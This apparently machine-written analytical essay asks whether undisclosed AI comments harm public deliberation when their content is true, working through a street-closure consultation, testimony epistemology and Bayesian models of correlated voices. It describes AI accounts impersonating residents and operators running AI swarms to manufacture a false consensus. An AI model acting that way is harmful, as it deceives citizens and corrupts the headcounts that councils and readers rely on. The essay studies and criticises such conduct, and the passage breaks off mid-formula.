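# Does undisclosed AI participation harm public deliberation when what it says is accurate?

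## The question and the terms it depends on

Undisclosed AI participation in public deliberation means that an AI system writes contributions to a public discussion and readers take them for the work of people. It happens on forums and social media, and it can happen in government consultations. Much of the worry about AI in politics concerns falsehood. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, report widespread concern that language models will spread misinformation at scale. A narrower question is whether anyone is worse off for not knowing that an AI wrote a contribution when everything in it is true.

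### One street, 100 comments

Suppose a council wants to close a street to cars and opens an online consultation. The page collects 100 comments, each under a person's name and marked "for" or "against". Sixty residents wrote one comment each, 30 for and 30 against. The other 40 comments come from accounts that one person or organisation, the operator, runs using one AI model. All 40 favour the closure, and they cite the council's traffic count, the width of the pavement and the results of a similar closure in the next town. Every sentence in them is true, so none claims to come from someone who lives on the street. The page shows 70 comments for the closure and 30 against, even though the residents who commented were evenly split.

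A fact-checker could read all forty comments and find no errors. But readers who see seventy names marked "for" conclude that seventy people want the closure, which is not stated anywhere on the page. It is more useful to apply "accurate" only to the claims made in the comments, and to treat the human name above an AI's comment as part of the concealment, whose effects are in dispute. Counting the name as a false statement would mean that undisclosed AI participation is by definition never wholly accurate, and would leave open how the false name affects anyone.

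The consultation also differs from a vote. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026), written after the November 2026 US ballots on data centres, calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because each voter registers and each vote counts once. A planning department's inbox lacks these safeguards, and Sanchez thinks AI has made the comments in it easier to produce and much harder to trust. Still, officials can consider the reasons in the comments and ignore how many there are, which they cannot do with a ballot.

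### The terms

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and information about a shared question before opinions settle or someone makes a decision. In the definition from Blacksher and colleagues (2012) on the DECIDERS Project's *public deliberation* page, participants should also have "balanced, factual information" and may revise their views as they learn from each other.

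Of those two adjectives, "factual" applies to each statement and "balanced" to the whole set. If the forty comments say that the next town's closure brought fewer collisions and quieter evenings, but omit that bus journeys there grew six minutes longer, each statement is accurate but the set is unbalanced. Here, "accurate" without qualification means only that each statement is true, not that the whole picture is fair. Human advocates select their facts too, and nobody expects a resident who wants the closure to look up the bus times.

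According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, we form a belief on testimony whenever someone tells us something and we accept it. The clearest examples are statements whose grounds the hearer does not check. When a neighbour writes, "My mother's wheelchair doesn't fit past the parked cars," other readers have only the neighbour's word for it. An AI account that keeps to the truth cannot write that about itself, because it has no mother, so it will tend to use facts that people could look up. But few people look them up, and readers who accept a traffic figure without checking it are also relying on testimony.

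The provenance of a contribution is who or what produced it and the evidence it was based on. When the operator is concealed, readers can't tell who or what produced the contribution, but they may still be able to see the evidence, as when a comment names the traffic count it relies on.

Independence takes more care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the result that made the idea famous, which Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and if their chances of being right are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and the probability approaches 1. In the most common modern version the independence holds once the truth of the matter is fixed. For two sources A and B:

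P(A right and B right | truth) = P(A right | truth) × P(B right | truth)

If A and B are independent, someone who already knows the truth and then learns that A got it wrong has no further reason to expect that B did. Even people who have never met can fail this condition. The encyclopedia calls it a "tempting mistake" to infer independence from the fact that voters do not influence each other, because their judgments are also linked by common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts and methods, or even the same heat or noise in the room. Sixty residents who read the same council leaflet are not fully independent, and forty accounts that run on one model and follow one operator's instructions are presumably much less so. The effective number of voices measures this shortfall. It is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the related ones.

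Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the closure would cut collisions and what the residents want are both such questions, but the second is answered by counting residents, not by pooling judgments. The figure of 70 to 30 can therefore be read as evidence that the closure is a good idea or as evidence that people want it. The forty AI comments may be worth something as evidence that the closure is a good idea, since they contain true and relevant facts, but they are not evidence of what people want, because they don't represent any resident's view. Perceived consensus, meaning how much agreement people believe there is, can refer to agreement in judgments or in preferences.

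### Who or what is behind an account

In the simplest arrangement, one operator runs one AI account, which adds a voice to the discussion that belongs to none of the participants. University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on Reddit, and a user who argued with one of those accounts was in this situation, as far as that user could see.

In the street case one operator runs many accounts, so a single decision appears on the page as forty. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, recounts a far larger real example. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 accounts on X that impersonated Americans. The closest match to the street case is the UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference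 in a public health consultation* (2026) describes research on it by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as fraudulent. Almost all of these addressed a single question, on restricting the sale of disposable vapes, and opposed restrictions. Four in five valid respondents favoured the restrictions, so removing the bots reversed the apparent balance of opinion. The bots may not have used a language model, so the case is evidence about false headcounts more than about AI.

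The most elaborate version is the malicious AI swarm, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, the University of British Columbia's January 2026 announcement of that article, still described full-scale swarms as theoretical. The forty accounts on the street need few of these capabilities, because they post only once, on one site.

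Now suppose there is no operator, and thirty residents separately ask the same chatbot about the closure and post comments based on its replies. Each name on the page belongs to a person who chose to speak, so the page gives a fair count of what they want. But their reasons are not independent. If the model is wrong about where the diverted traffic will go, all thirty may repeat the error without having talked to each other. This is an almost pure case of the common-cause problem from the jury theorems, and a rule against fake accounts would not prevent it.

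Last, a person may post text that an AI wrote. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for this in written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They had a language model summarise texts from before the release of ChatGPT and write full texts from the summaries, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the machine versions. When they applied it to recent texts, they found undisclosed AI writing rising steadily in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. Readers of such a statement may be wrong about who chose the words, but they still know who is accountable for them, which matters more for many purposes.

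Only the operator with many accounts submits comments under more names than there are people who chose to speak. Arguments about "AI comments" in general tend to treat these cases as the same, but a policy that suits the vape consultation could be absurd for a resident who used a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph.

### Harm compared with what?

Something is harmful if it leaves people worse off than some alternative would, and AI participation can be compared with at least three alternatives.

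Without the AI, the street page would show 30 to 30. Compared with that, the forty accounts mislead everyone who looks at the total, but removing them would also remove the facts they posted. If no resident had posted the results from the next town, readers would then know less about what closures do. On this comparison, the operator has made people worse informed about their neighbours' views and possibly better informed about closures.

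Suppose instead that the same forty comments stay up, with every fact intact, and each carries an AI label, a visible notice that an AI generated it. Readers who want to know what residents think can set the forty aside, and they find an even split. This comparison isolates the effect of the concealment. It also removes most of the operator's defence, since the useful information never depended on the false names. But the label does little good if the counter at the top of the page still includes labelled comments in the total. Some readers may also skip anything with a label, true or not, and so miss information because of the disclosure. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot can broaden the range of arguments in an online discussion even when people know what it is, so a discussion with labelled AI can still differ from one with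 no AI.

The remaining alternative is a human campaigner who types the same forty true comments by hand under forty invented names. The page still shows 70 to 30, so the AI has added nothing to the harm. That conclusion depends on holding the number of comments fixed. If effort is held fixed instead, and the campaigner can type only four comments in an evening, the page shows 34 to 30. An AI that turns the same effort into forty comments then accounts for most of the distortion.

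Schroeder and colleagues rely on cost in this way when they discuss the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take the episode to show that cost, pace and trial and error limit human operators, and that AI could remove those limits. But the finding is also consistent with fake accounts persuading few people whoever runs them, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

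Whether a single AI account does harm by posting one true and useful comment also depends on the alternative. Compared with no AI, the tally moves from 30–30 to 31–30 and readers gain a fact, which looks like a small improvement. Compared with a labelled account, readers lose the chance to know that the commenter is an AI. Compared with a human stranger who posts the same words under an invented name, it is hard to find any difference on the page. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether it did harm, because each has a different alternative in mind.

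### Manufactured agreement as a danger of its own

The best-known argument that public deliberation needs more than true statements comes from the swarm article, which Schroeder and 21 co-authors published in *Science* on 22 January 2026 as a Policy Forum. The article draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It describes the harms it traces as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms rank and moderate content. Jonas Kunst, the last author, told UBC that he and his co-authors were "not predicting outcomes".

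The printed article warns of swarms "engineering a synthetic consensus", in which many accounts under common control create an appearance of wide agreement. In its words, "A chorus of seemingly independent voices creates a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". The sentence that people tend to quote, "The danger isn't only false content — it's synthetic consensus", is not in the article. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the first author, said it in the university's announcement, and Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* has a close variant.

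The argument then takes two routes. The first concerns social norms: people who believe that most others hold a view move towards it, and according to the paper they do so more in response to their peers than to the evidence. The second concerns information. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgments, so readers who mistake coordinated accounts for independent ones will give their agreement too much weight. Neither effect requires a false statement, so the forty comments on the street would be enough to produce either.

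That extension is fair, but it goes beyond most of the article, which is about factual deception such as misleading information and fabricated narratives. The article comes closest to the accurate case when it considers defensive AI agents that spread correct information against a manipulation campaign. It says that even these agents must carry overt labels, and that if they flood a platform "human voices could vanish into synthetic content". On this view, the volume of AI content could do harm even when the content is accurate and labeled.

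By the same logic, their main remedy is for platforms to look for suspicious coordination and doubtful provenance, and to put "procedural legitimacy (authentic, independent actors) over semantic truth". No central arbiter then has to decide what is true. Under this approach, a detector working as intended would flag the street operator, whose comments contain no errors.

Marcus and colleagues put the point more bluntly in their essay: "When one operator can speak through thousands of masks, that independence collapses." They say the wisdom of crowds works only if the crowd is made up of distinct individuals. They are right about the operator, but their view of independence is a little too simple, because thirty distinct residents who use the same chatbot can share an error as thoroughly as one operator's accounts do. Their argument depends most on whether readers treat such voices as separate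 evidence and whether this changes their minds, which experiments would have to settle.

### The case for the true statement

One argument against all this is that a true and relevant statement helps the person who reads it, whoever wrote it. If a resident reads in one of the forty comments that the fire brigade has approved the plan, and it has, the resident has learned something useful. Neither the author's identity nor the other thirty-nine comments make that information less true.

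The U.S. Supreme Court made a version of this argument in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), a case about corporate spending on a Massachusetts referendum. It held that the worth of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". In *Talley v. California*, the Court noted that colonial patriots often had to hide their authorship from English-controlled courts, and that nobody knew who had written the Letters of Junius, a series of political letters from before the American Revolution. Readers could still weigh those letters without knowing who wrote them. The argument can also appeal to people who see danger in AI. Summerfield and colleagues count accurate and balanced information for voters among the technology's possible benefits, and Summerfield is also one of the swarm article's 22 authors.

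The precedents support only part of the argument. *Bellotti* was about whether a state may silence a speaker, not whether readers are better off knowing who the speaker is, and the corporations in it were not posing as forty citizens. Junius used a pseudonym, but not to simulate a crowd. The argument is strongest when readers can check a statement and judge it only by its content. It barely applies to the figure of 70 to 30, which none of the commenters wrote, and it is weaker when readers cannot check a claim and can judge it only by who made it.

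## What readers lose when they do not know who is speaking

### Arguments, reports and personal experience

Three comments on the street closure might read like this. "Drivers can still reach every house from Station Road, so the closure cuts nobody off." "The junction handles 4,000 cars a day." "I live on the corner and can't sleep with the window open."

Anyone with a map can check the claim about Station Road and see whether the conclusion follows. If it does, a reader who learns that an AI wrote the argument has no reason to reconsider it. The traffic figure depends more on the speaker, because readers who don't look it up must rely on the commenter's care and knowledge. The complaint about sleep depends entirely on the speaker, because it has no basis if the author does not live on the corner.

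That complaint, like the remark about a mother's wheelchair, would be false coming from an AI, so accurate AI comments can't include either one. Considering only accurate comments therefore leaves out those for which the author matters most, and makes the operator's case look better than it often would in practice. Language models easily produce such false statements. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, reports that models asked to write a diary from their own point of view often describe a human life. According to Šekrst, such output is evidence for what it reports only if, roughly, the "I" refers to something and the thing reported helped produce the report. "I can't sleep" from an AI account meets neither condition, because there is no sleeper and no noise has kept one awake.

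An operator can use careful wording to get some of the force of a personal report without writing anything false. "We've waited long enough for this" is false from an AI account, because "we" includes the author among the street's residents. "Parents worry about that crossing" is true if some parents do, and it makes no claim about its author. But when it appears under a human name on a local consultation page, many readers will take it as the words of a worried parent.

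### Reasons to believe a stranger

The remaining dispute is mostly about factual reports that readers take on trust. People seem to trust such reports even when they know a machine wrote them. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat AI systems as informants by default: they argue with chatbots, get frustrated when a chatbot dodges a question, and cite its answers in discussions. The paper's evidence is partly introspection, and its claim excludes researchers and others who verify every output. But if readers trust an acknowledged chatbot this much, they probably trust an account that looks like a neighbour's at least as much.

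Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to believe what others tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. If an undisclosed AI correctly says that a junction handles 4,000 cars a day, a global reductionist would defend the reader's belief by reasoning that someone has said so and people mostly say true things, so the figure is probably right. But the reader learned that people mostly say true things from dealing with people, and is now applying it to an AI. The conclusion is still true and nobody could blame the reader, but the reason for it doesn't fit the case.

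A local reductionist holds that a reader needs reasons to trust this particular speaker on this occasion. When the speaker is a stranger, those reasons have to come from the context. Someone who comments on a page about the street probably lives nearby and would look foolish to the neighbours if the figure were wrong. Neither is true of the AI account, and the reader believes both only because of the name above the comment.

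Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think this asks too much. A visitor to a strange country can believe a passer-by's directions to the hotel while knowing next to nothing about the passer-by. They hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater, meaning a reason to think the statement is false or unlikely to be true. A reader who has no idea that an AI wrote the comment has no defeater, and so is entitled to believe it. Concealment withholds possible defeaters. If the AI is accurate, that might even help, since a reader who learned about the AI and dismissed its figure would give up a true belief. But Reid based the entitlement on human nature, which he thought disposes people to tell the truth. That doesn't support trusting a language model, which would need its own record of accuracy.

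The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection to non-reductionism also applies to undisclosed AI. She imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder, who knows nothing about aliens, including whether they write fiction, has no specific reason to doubt the report. Believing it would still be irrational, so a lack of doubts can't be enough to justify believing a report. The finder at least knows that aliens dropped the notebook, whereas readers of the consultation page see a neighbour's name on the AI's comment and don't know that an AI wrote it.

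None of this depends on whether an AI can make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that claims about what a speaker does in asserting something leave the debate about hearers "wide open".

### Reliable words without a believer

Some philosophers hold that testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker already has. If a language model knows nothing, this "transmission view" implies that nobody can come to know the traffic figure from its testimony, even when the figure is right. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher. She has read the textbooks on evolution and correctly tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. The children still seem to learn it from her. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, summarizes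 her conclusion that a person's reliability as a speaker makes their testimony a source of knowledge, regardless of their reliability as a believer.

The view most favorable to a hidden AI is that readers can learn from its statements about traffic if those statements are dependably true, whether or not anything in the model counts as a belief. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. But the source still matters in their framework, because trustworthy AI agents have to demonstrate their competence, supported by technical systems for provenance. A hidden AI may be competent, but nobody can demonstrate this to readers who don't know that they are reading an AI.

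Lackey holds that a hearer's belief is justified only if the speaker's words are reliable and the hearer has a positive reason to accept them. In one of her examples, Helen, who is normally reliable, tells Fred that her friend Lucy is a trustworthy expert on birds. Helen is wrong. Lucy then tells Fred that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. Fred has an excellent reason to believe her, but on Lackey's view his belief is not justified, because Lucy is not a reliable source. Zimmerman objects that nobody would ordinarily call Fred unjustified. Zimmerman's discussion treats Lucy's claim as false, but albatrosses do have the largest wingspan of any living bird, so Fred is a better match for someone who reads an accurate comment from a source they have misjudged.

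Zimmerman also asks which method Fred is using. It could be "trust Lucy about birds", which is a bad method, or "trust people in the areas where Helen calls them experts", which is a good one. The same problem arises for someone reading a comment about the street. "Believe what this AI says about published traffic counts" may be an excellent method, "believe named residents on a consultation page" is probably middling, and "believe what a campaigner's software says about the campaign" sounds poor. All three describe the same person reading the same comment, so the AI's reliability alone doesn't settle whether the reader is justified in believing the comment. If the operator disclosed the AI, readers could decide which description to go by. Without disclosure, they can only use the one about residents.

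Listeners may also care about more than the words. Zimmerman argues that if Stella's pupils found out why she rejects what she teaches, many might come to share her outlook, which suggests that they had assumed she believed what she taught. Someone who reads that the next town's closure led to fewer collisions probably assumes that the commenter has thought about closures and decided in favour of them. An AI can report the collisions accurately even though nobody has weighed them against the longer bus journeys.

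### Someone to answer for the statement

People who tell each other things take on obligations, and some philosophers think these obligations justify the hearer's belief. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. On his account, a speaker who openly tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and this makes the utterance a reason to believe it. Ordinary evidence, such as a fingerprint, can be left by accident, whereas a speaker must intend to give their word.

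In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) describes a man who looks as if he needs to know the time and a woman who tells him that it is noon. If he treats this as no reason to believe that it's noon, he slights her, unless he doubts something else, such as her watch. He would not be slighting her if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else. In Hinchman's definition, S tells A that p when A recognises that S, in asserting p, intends A to gain an entitlement to believe p through this very recognition. In return, S owes A a reason if a third person challenges him, and A can criticise S for misleading him if she has none.

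The AI's comment about the junction doesn't fit this definition. A language model probably has no such intention. The operator does want readers to believe the figure, but by recognising the intention of a resident who doesn't exist, so nobody has actually invited readers to take the comment at its word.

If a friend challenges the figure, a reader can reply, "Ruth Marsh said so on the consultation page," and leave her to justify it. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls this normal response "epistemic buck-passing". But if Ruth Marsh is one of the forty invented names, she does not exist and cannot justify the figure. Nickel adds that the practice makes speakers more reliable, because people who know they may be asked to justify a claim try to say only what they can support. An operator behind invented names has less reason to be careful, though the fear of exposure may encourage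 some care.

According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a hearer may acquire a right to complain if a statement turns out to be false. A reader who lacks that right never needs it when the statement is true. They are like a homeowner whose insurer does not exist but whose house never burns down, who lacks insurance without suffering a loss.

Critics doubt that an assurance gives any reason to believe. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. It is hard to see why your belief should be better supported than hers just because the friend was speaking to you. *The epistemology of testimonial trust* presents the problem as a dilemma. If an assurance gives a reason even when the speaker is unreliable, trust creates reasons from nothing. If it gives one only when the speaker is reliable,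 the speaker's reliability seems to supply the whole reason.

This problem for the assurance view is worse in a consultation, because commenters there address the council and the other residents are bystanders, like Evelyn. On the strict version of the view, a speaker assures only the intended audience, so those residents never had an assurance to lose, though Nickel himself sees no need to exclude bystanders. The view fits a forum much better, because people there answer each other directly and ask for reasons. A Reddit user who argues with a hidden AI therefore loses more than somebody who scrolls past its comment about the street. The user mainly loses the ability to hold someone to account, and the case that they also lose a reason to believe what the AI says is weaker.

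### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use accountability to argue that machines cannot testify. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that a speaker who asserts something makes a commitment to defend it with reasons and act in keeping with it. Brandom's example of someone who can't yet do this is a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but doesn't know that this is a reason to leave. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment, and most writers on AI ethics agree that machines cannot be held responsible for anything. If so, a machine cannot assert or testify, and its output gives nobody a reason for belief unless a person vouches for it. A "testimony gap" occurs when nobody vouches for the output, or when people blame someone for machine claims that this person could not have checked.

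Sparrow and Flenady think the gap usually goes unnoticed because somebody has already vouched for the machine by the time anyone relies on it. Nobody has vouched for the forty comments, even if the operator checked every one. The wider community has to be able to judge that the person vouching is suitably placed and qualified, perhaps through a professional body or a record of sound judgment. It cannot do that for an operator whom nobody can identify, though a resident who signs a chatbot's comment can at least answer for it.

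The argument goes too far as a claim about reasons for belief. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs are like the squawks of Brandom's imagined parrot, which squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom says the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, but he allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, just as one can from a photocell. So reliable output does give anyone who knows its record a reason to believe it. Sparrow and Flenady answer that the listener is responsible for the inference. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the output gives no reason to believe. They also accept that a suitable person may vouch for a machine just because they have observed it to be reliable over time, without an explanation of how it works.

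In the parrot example, a listener who knows that the speaker is a parrot can treat its squawk as an instrument reading and ask how often it is right. A reader who mistakes an AI for a neighbour doesn't know to ask this about the AI, and no neighbour is actually vouching for the claim.

The premise about responsibility is also open to dispute. Sparrow and Flenady base it on the idea that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that give talk of remorse and punishment its meaning. They concede that this is controversial, and ask readers only to agree that machines are not full moral agents. In a footnote, they add that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, which they think bears on whether it has the concept "red". Driverless cars, which they mention in their introduction, do stop at red lights. But this doesn't show that a car could be blamed for failing to stop, so that part of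 their argument still holds.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take an intermediate position, proposing that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they draw from the way assertion develops. They reject both the view that a chatbot asserts things as somebody's proxy and the view that chatbot assertion is a useful fiction. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends modelling AI systems as human testifiers when deciding how far to defer to them, without supposing that they are human. This is sensible for someone who knows they are dealing with an AI and can ask where the comparison fails. The readers on the street are not making a comparison, because they think the testifier is human.

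In the street example, the gap comes mostly from the concealment rather than the AI. A campaigner who typed the forty comments by hand under invented names would be a moral agent, but readers would still have nobody to question until someone discovered the deception. After that, the campaigner could be sued or shamed, and so could the AI's operator. The gap shrinks when a comment names its evidence. "The council's count found 4,000 cars a day" sends readers to the council, which answers for its figures, so they need the commenter only to tell them where to look.

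### Right by luck

Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. Most philosophers think knowledge rules out this kind of luck. Lackey therefore requires testimony to be safe and sensitive as well as reliable. Roughly, a statement is safe if the speaker could not easily have been wrong in making it, and sensitive if the speaker would not have made it had it been false.

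Suppose one operator gives the model the council's documents and rejects every sentence they don't support, while another asks for forty persuasive comments and posts them unread. This time the second operator's comments all happen to be right, and they match the first operator's word for word. Readers of the careful operator's comments can come to know how busy the junction is, but readers of the careless operator's comments gain only a true belief, because the same instructions could easily have produced a wrong number. The same would be true if a human campaigner had guessed correctly, so the luck has little to do with AI. But when the AI's role is concealed, readers don't know which operator they are dealing with, or even that there is an operator to ask about.

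The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases in which the speaker's belief is unsafe, meaning it could easily have been false, but the hearer's amounts to knowledge. Similarly, if council staff checked every figure on the page and deleted the wrong ones, a reader could hardly end up with a false number, even though the careless operator would still be guessing.

A reader who is mistaken about the author can also be right only by luck, if they believe a claim because of who they think made it. A reader who accepts the council's count because "someone who lives there would know" has reached a true conclusion from a false premise. A reader who would have accepted the count from anybody loses nothing by being wrong about who passed it on.

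Readers' luck in believing a true figure may not matter much for the decision about the street, because the council is acting on a true figure however its residents came to believe it. The luck matters more the next time, when readers return to the same source with no idea whether it will be accurate again.

### Tracing an error to its source

People normally protect themselves from bad sources by keeping track of who said what. When one statement turns out to be false, they lower their trust in everything else from the same speaker. This works only if they can tell which statements came from the same speaker.

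Readers who do not know that one source wrote many comments cannot use an error in one to judge the rest. Suppose that a source is either careful, with 99% of its factual statements true, or careless, with 60% true, and that readers think the two equally likely. Before checking anything, they should give each statement about an 80% chance of being true. Then somebody finds an error in one of forty comments. A careless source makes errors forty times as often as a careful one (40% against 1%), so the probability that this source is careful falls from 50% to about 2%. If readers know that the same source wrote all forty comments, they should now give each statement in the other thirty-nine about a 61% chance of being true. If they think that forty separate people wrote them, they have learned about only one person and should leave the other statements at about 80%.

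| What readers have checked | Trust in each remaining comment if they know that one source wrote all forty | Trust in each remaining comment if they think forty people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| One comment, which is false | 61% | 80% |
| Five comments, all true | 96% | 80% |

When every comment is true, readers never find an error, so the damage in the middle row never happens, but the bottom row still applies. After five successful checks, readers who knew the comments had a common source could trust the rest at 96%. Because the operator has hidden that source, they trust the rest at only 80%, which is less than a careful source deserves. An accurate operator would get more credit for each fact by signing all the comments, but gives up that credit to look like forty people.

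Readers who lack this safeguard also can't know that they don't need it, because the argument assumes that every statement is true and readers can't confirm that from the text alone. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) examine speakers who exploit the commitments that normally make public statements trustworthy, and propose ways to audit the chains of testimony and inference behind such statements. Forty invented names break the chain because they keep an auditor from tracing one comment to the next.

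Errors become hard to trace when one AI posts under many names. If it posted all forty comments under one lasting name, readers who found a mistake in one could check the rest, even if they never learned that the account was an AI. Citing evidence also helps, because if the council's traffic count proves faulty, readers can find every comment that cites it. But they can't trace a mistake in the shared model or the operator's instructions. The same problem arises when thirty residents each ask the same chatbot, even though they deceive no one about who they are.

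### The case for ignoring the author

One objection to all this is the old rule that people should judge a claim without regard to who makes it. It would be a fallacy to reject the argument about Station Road because a machine wrote it, or to accept it because a neighbour did. Knowing the author can make people worse judges, since they give weight to status and party loyalty even when these are irrelevant. Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, quotes Christoph Martin Wieland, an eighteenth-century magazine publisher who held that "the most nameless son of this earth" had the same right to speak as the president of the academy, if he had something clever to say. The essays signed "Publius" contributed to the debate on ratifying the United States Constitution. Anonymity also lets people speak who otherwise wouldn't. For example, a shop assistant whose employer opposes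 the closure can support it under another name without losing the job.

Moore argues that the usual choice between real names and anonymity is too crude. He separates durability, or how hard it is to drop one name and take another, from connectedness, or how far a person's words follow them into the rest of their life. People with disposable names can shed a bad reputation and start again, while people using real names may avoid argument because family and employers are watching. A lasting pseudonym not linked to the rest of someone's life could avoid both problems. Other participants can demand reasons from its user and point out when they contradict themselves, which is most of what he thinks a minimal exchange of arguments needs.

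Some evidence for this comes from the *Huffington Post*, which moved in two years from easy anonymity to verified accounts with pseudonyms, and then to comments through Facebook. Moore reports that, across 50 million comments, offensive language fell mostly when the site moved to lasting pseudonyms. After the move to Facebook, insults aimed at "you" became more frequent and commenters replied to each other less. Moore compared different periods, so other changes on the site or in the news may have contributed, and he calls the evidence "far from decisive".

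A single hidden AI account with a lasting name does rather well by these standards. It can give reasons when asked, and others can notice if it contradicts itself. The forty accounts do badly because one can say that the closure won't delay the buses while another admits that it will, and nobody can accuse the operator of inconsistency. Moore himself gives automated and paid commenters as examples of what anonymity makes possible when listeners can't judge a speaker's interests. He also mentions John Stuart Mill, who opposed the secret ballot because he thought that voters hold a share of public power and should be "answerable to the public" for how they use it. Mill's objection was to secret votes, so it applies to anonymous comments only when a council counts them as if they were votes.

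The rule that readers should judge the claim and not the claimant also covers less than it seems to. A court judges a barrister's argument on its merits, but it properly considers a witness's credibility when weighing their evidence. Readers who don't check the traffic figure are relying on the commenter as a court relies on a witness. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, argues that hearers should expect less of anonymous statements, because there are few ways to hold unidentified speakers to their responsibilities. Readers can make that adjustment when a comment is labelled "Anonymous". Paterson, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, defines anonymous speech as speech that intentionally blocks identification of the speaker, and distinguishes speech under a pseudonym from speech that makes its anonymity part of the message. An AI comment signed "Ruth Marsh" blocks identification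 without telling readers, so they still expect as much of it as they would of a comment by a person with that name.

Defenders of disclosure can add that an anonymous author is still one person with one body of experience. Someone who reads a comment from "A Resident" does not know who wrote it, but may reasonably suppose that one person saw or thought something and chose to say so. Publius was an exception, since Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay all wrote under that name. The exception was harmless because anyone who counted names would have found too few authors, whereas the street operator makes readers count too many.

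This reply doesn't apply to the argument about Station Road, which doesn't depend on the writer's experience. It also assumes that one name means one person, which a cautious reader could never fully rely on, because people have often written under several names or signed letters that a campaign drafted for them. And for a single AI account, the reply may be wrong about which writer informs readers better. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has no experience of crossing this street, but it may give readers better information about street closures in general than "A Resident" could. The reply is much stronger when there are forty accounts, because readers who think they have heard from forty people are wrong about how many separate judgments they have, however good the facts are.

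## How much agreement is worth when the voices share a source

Readers who mistake forty comments from one source for forty separate judgments will give them too much weight. The size of the error depends on how much each extra judgment should add, which can be calculated in simple cases.

### Ten voices or one

Suppose a reader thinks the claim that the closure would reduce collisions is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A commenter who is right about such things 60% of the time then says that it would. That commenter would say so 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so the comment is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

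If ten such commenters say it, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the reader multiplies by 1.5 ten times:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and ten commenters who are each right 60% of the time endorse it. If they judged it independently, the odds that it is true rise to 58 to 1, or 98%. If nine of them copied the first, the reader should count only one of them and stay at 60%, but the page looks the same in both cases.

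A comment on the other side divides the odds by 1.5, so among equally reliable, independent commenters only the margin matters. The street's 70 to 30 split would then give odds of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1, which is far more certainty than anyone should have about a street closure. If the thirty residents on each side cancel out and the forty accounts count as one commenter, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Even that may be too high, because an operator who wants the street closed will post forty comments in favour whether or not the closure would reduce collisions. The accounts' verdict should then leave the odds unchanged, and only the facts in their comments can give a reader reason to change them.

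Condorcet's jury theorem makes the same point about majorities, and its formula shows how fast the benefit grows. For an odd number N of independent voters who are each right with probability p,

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

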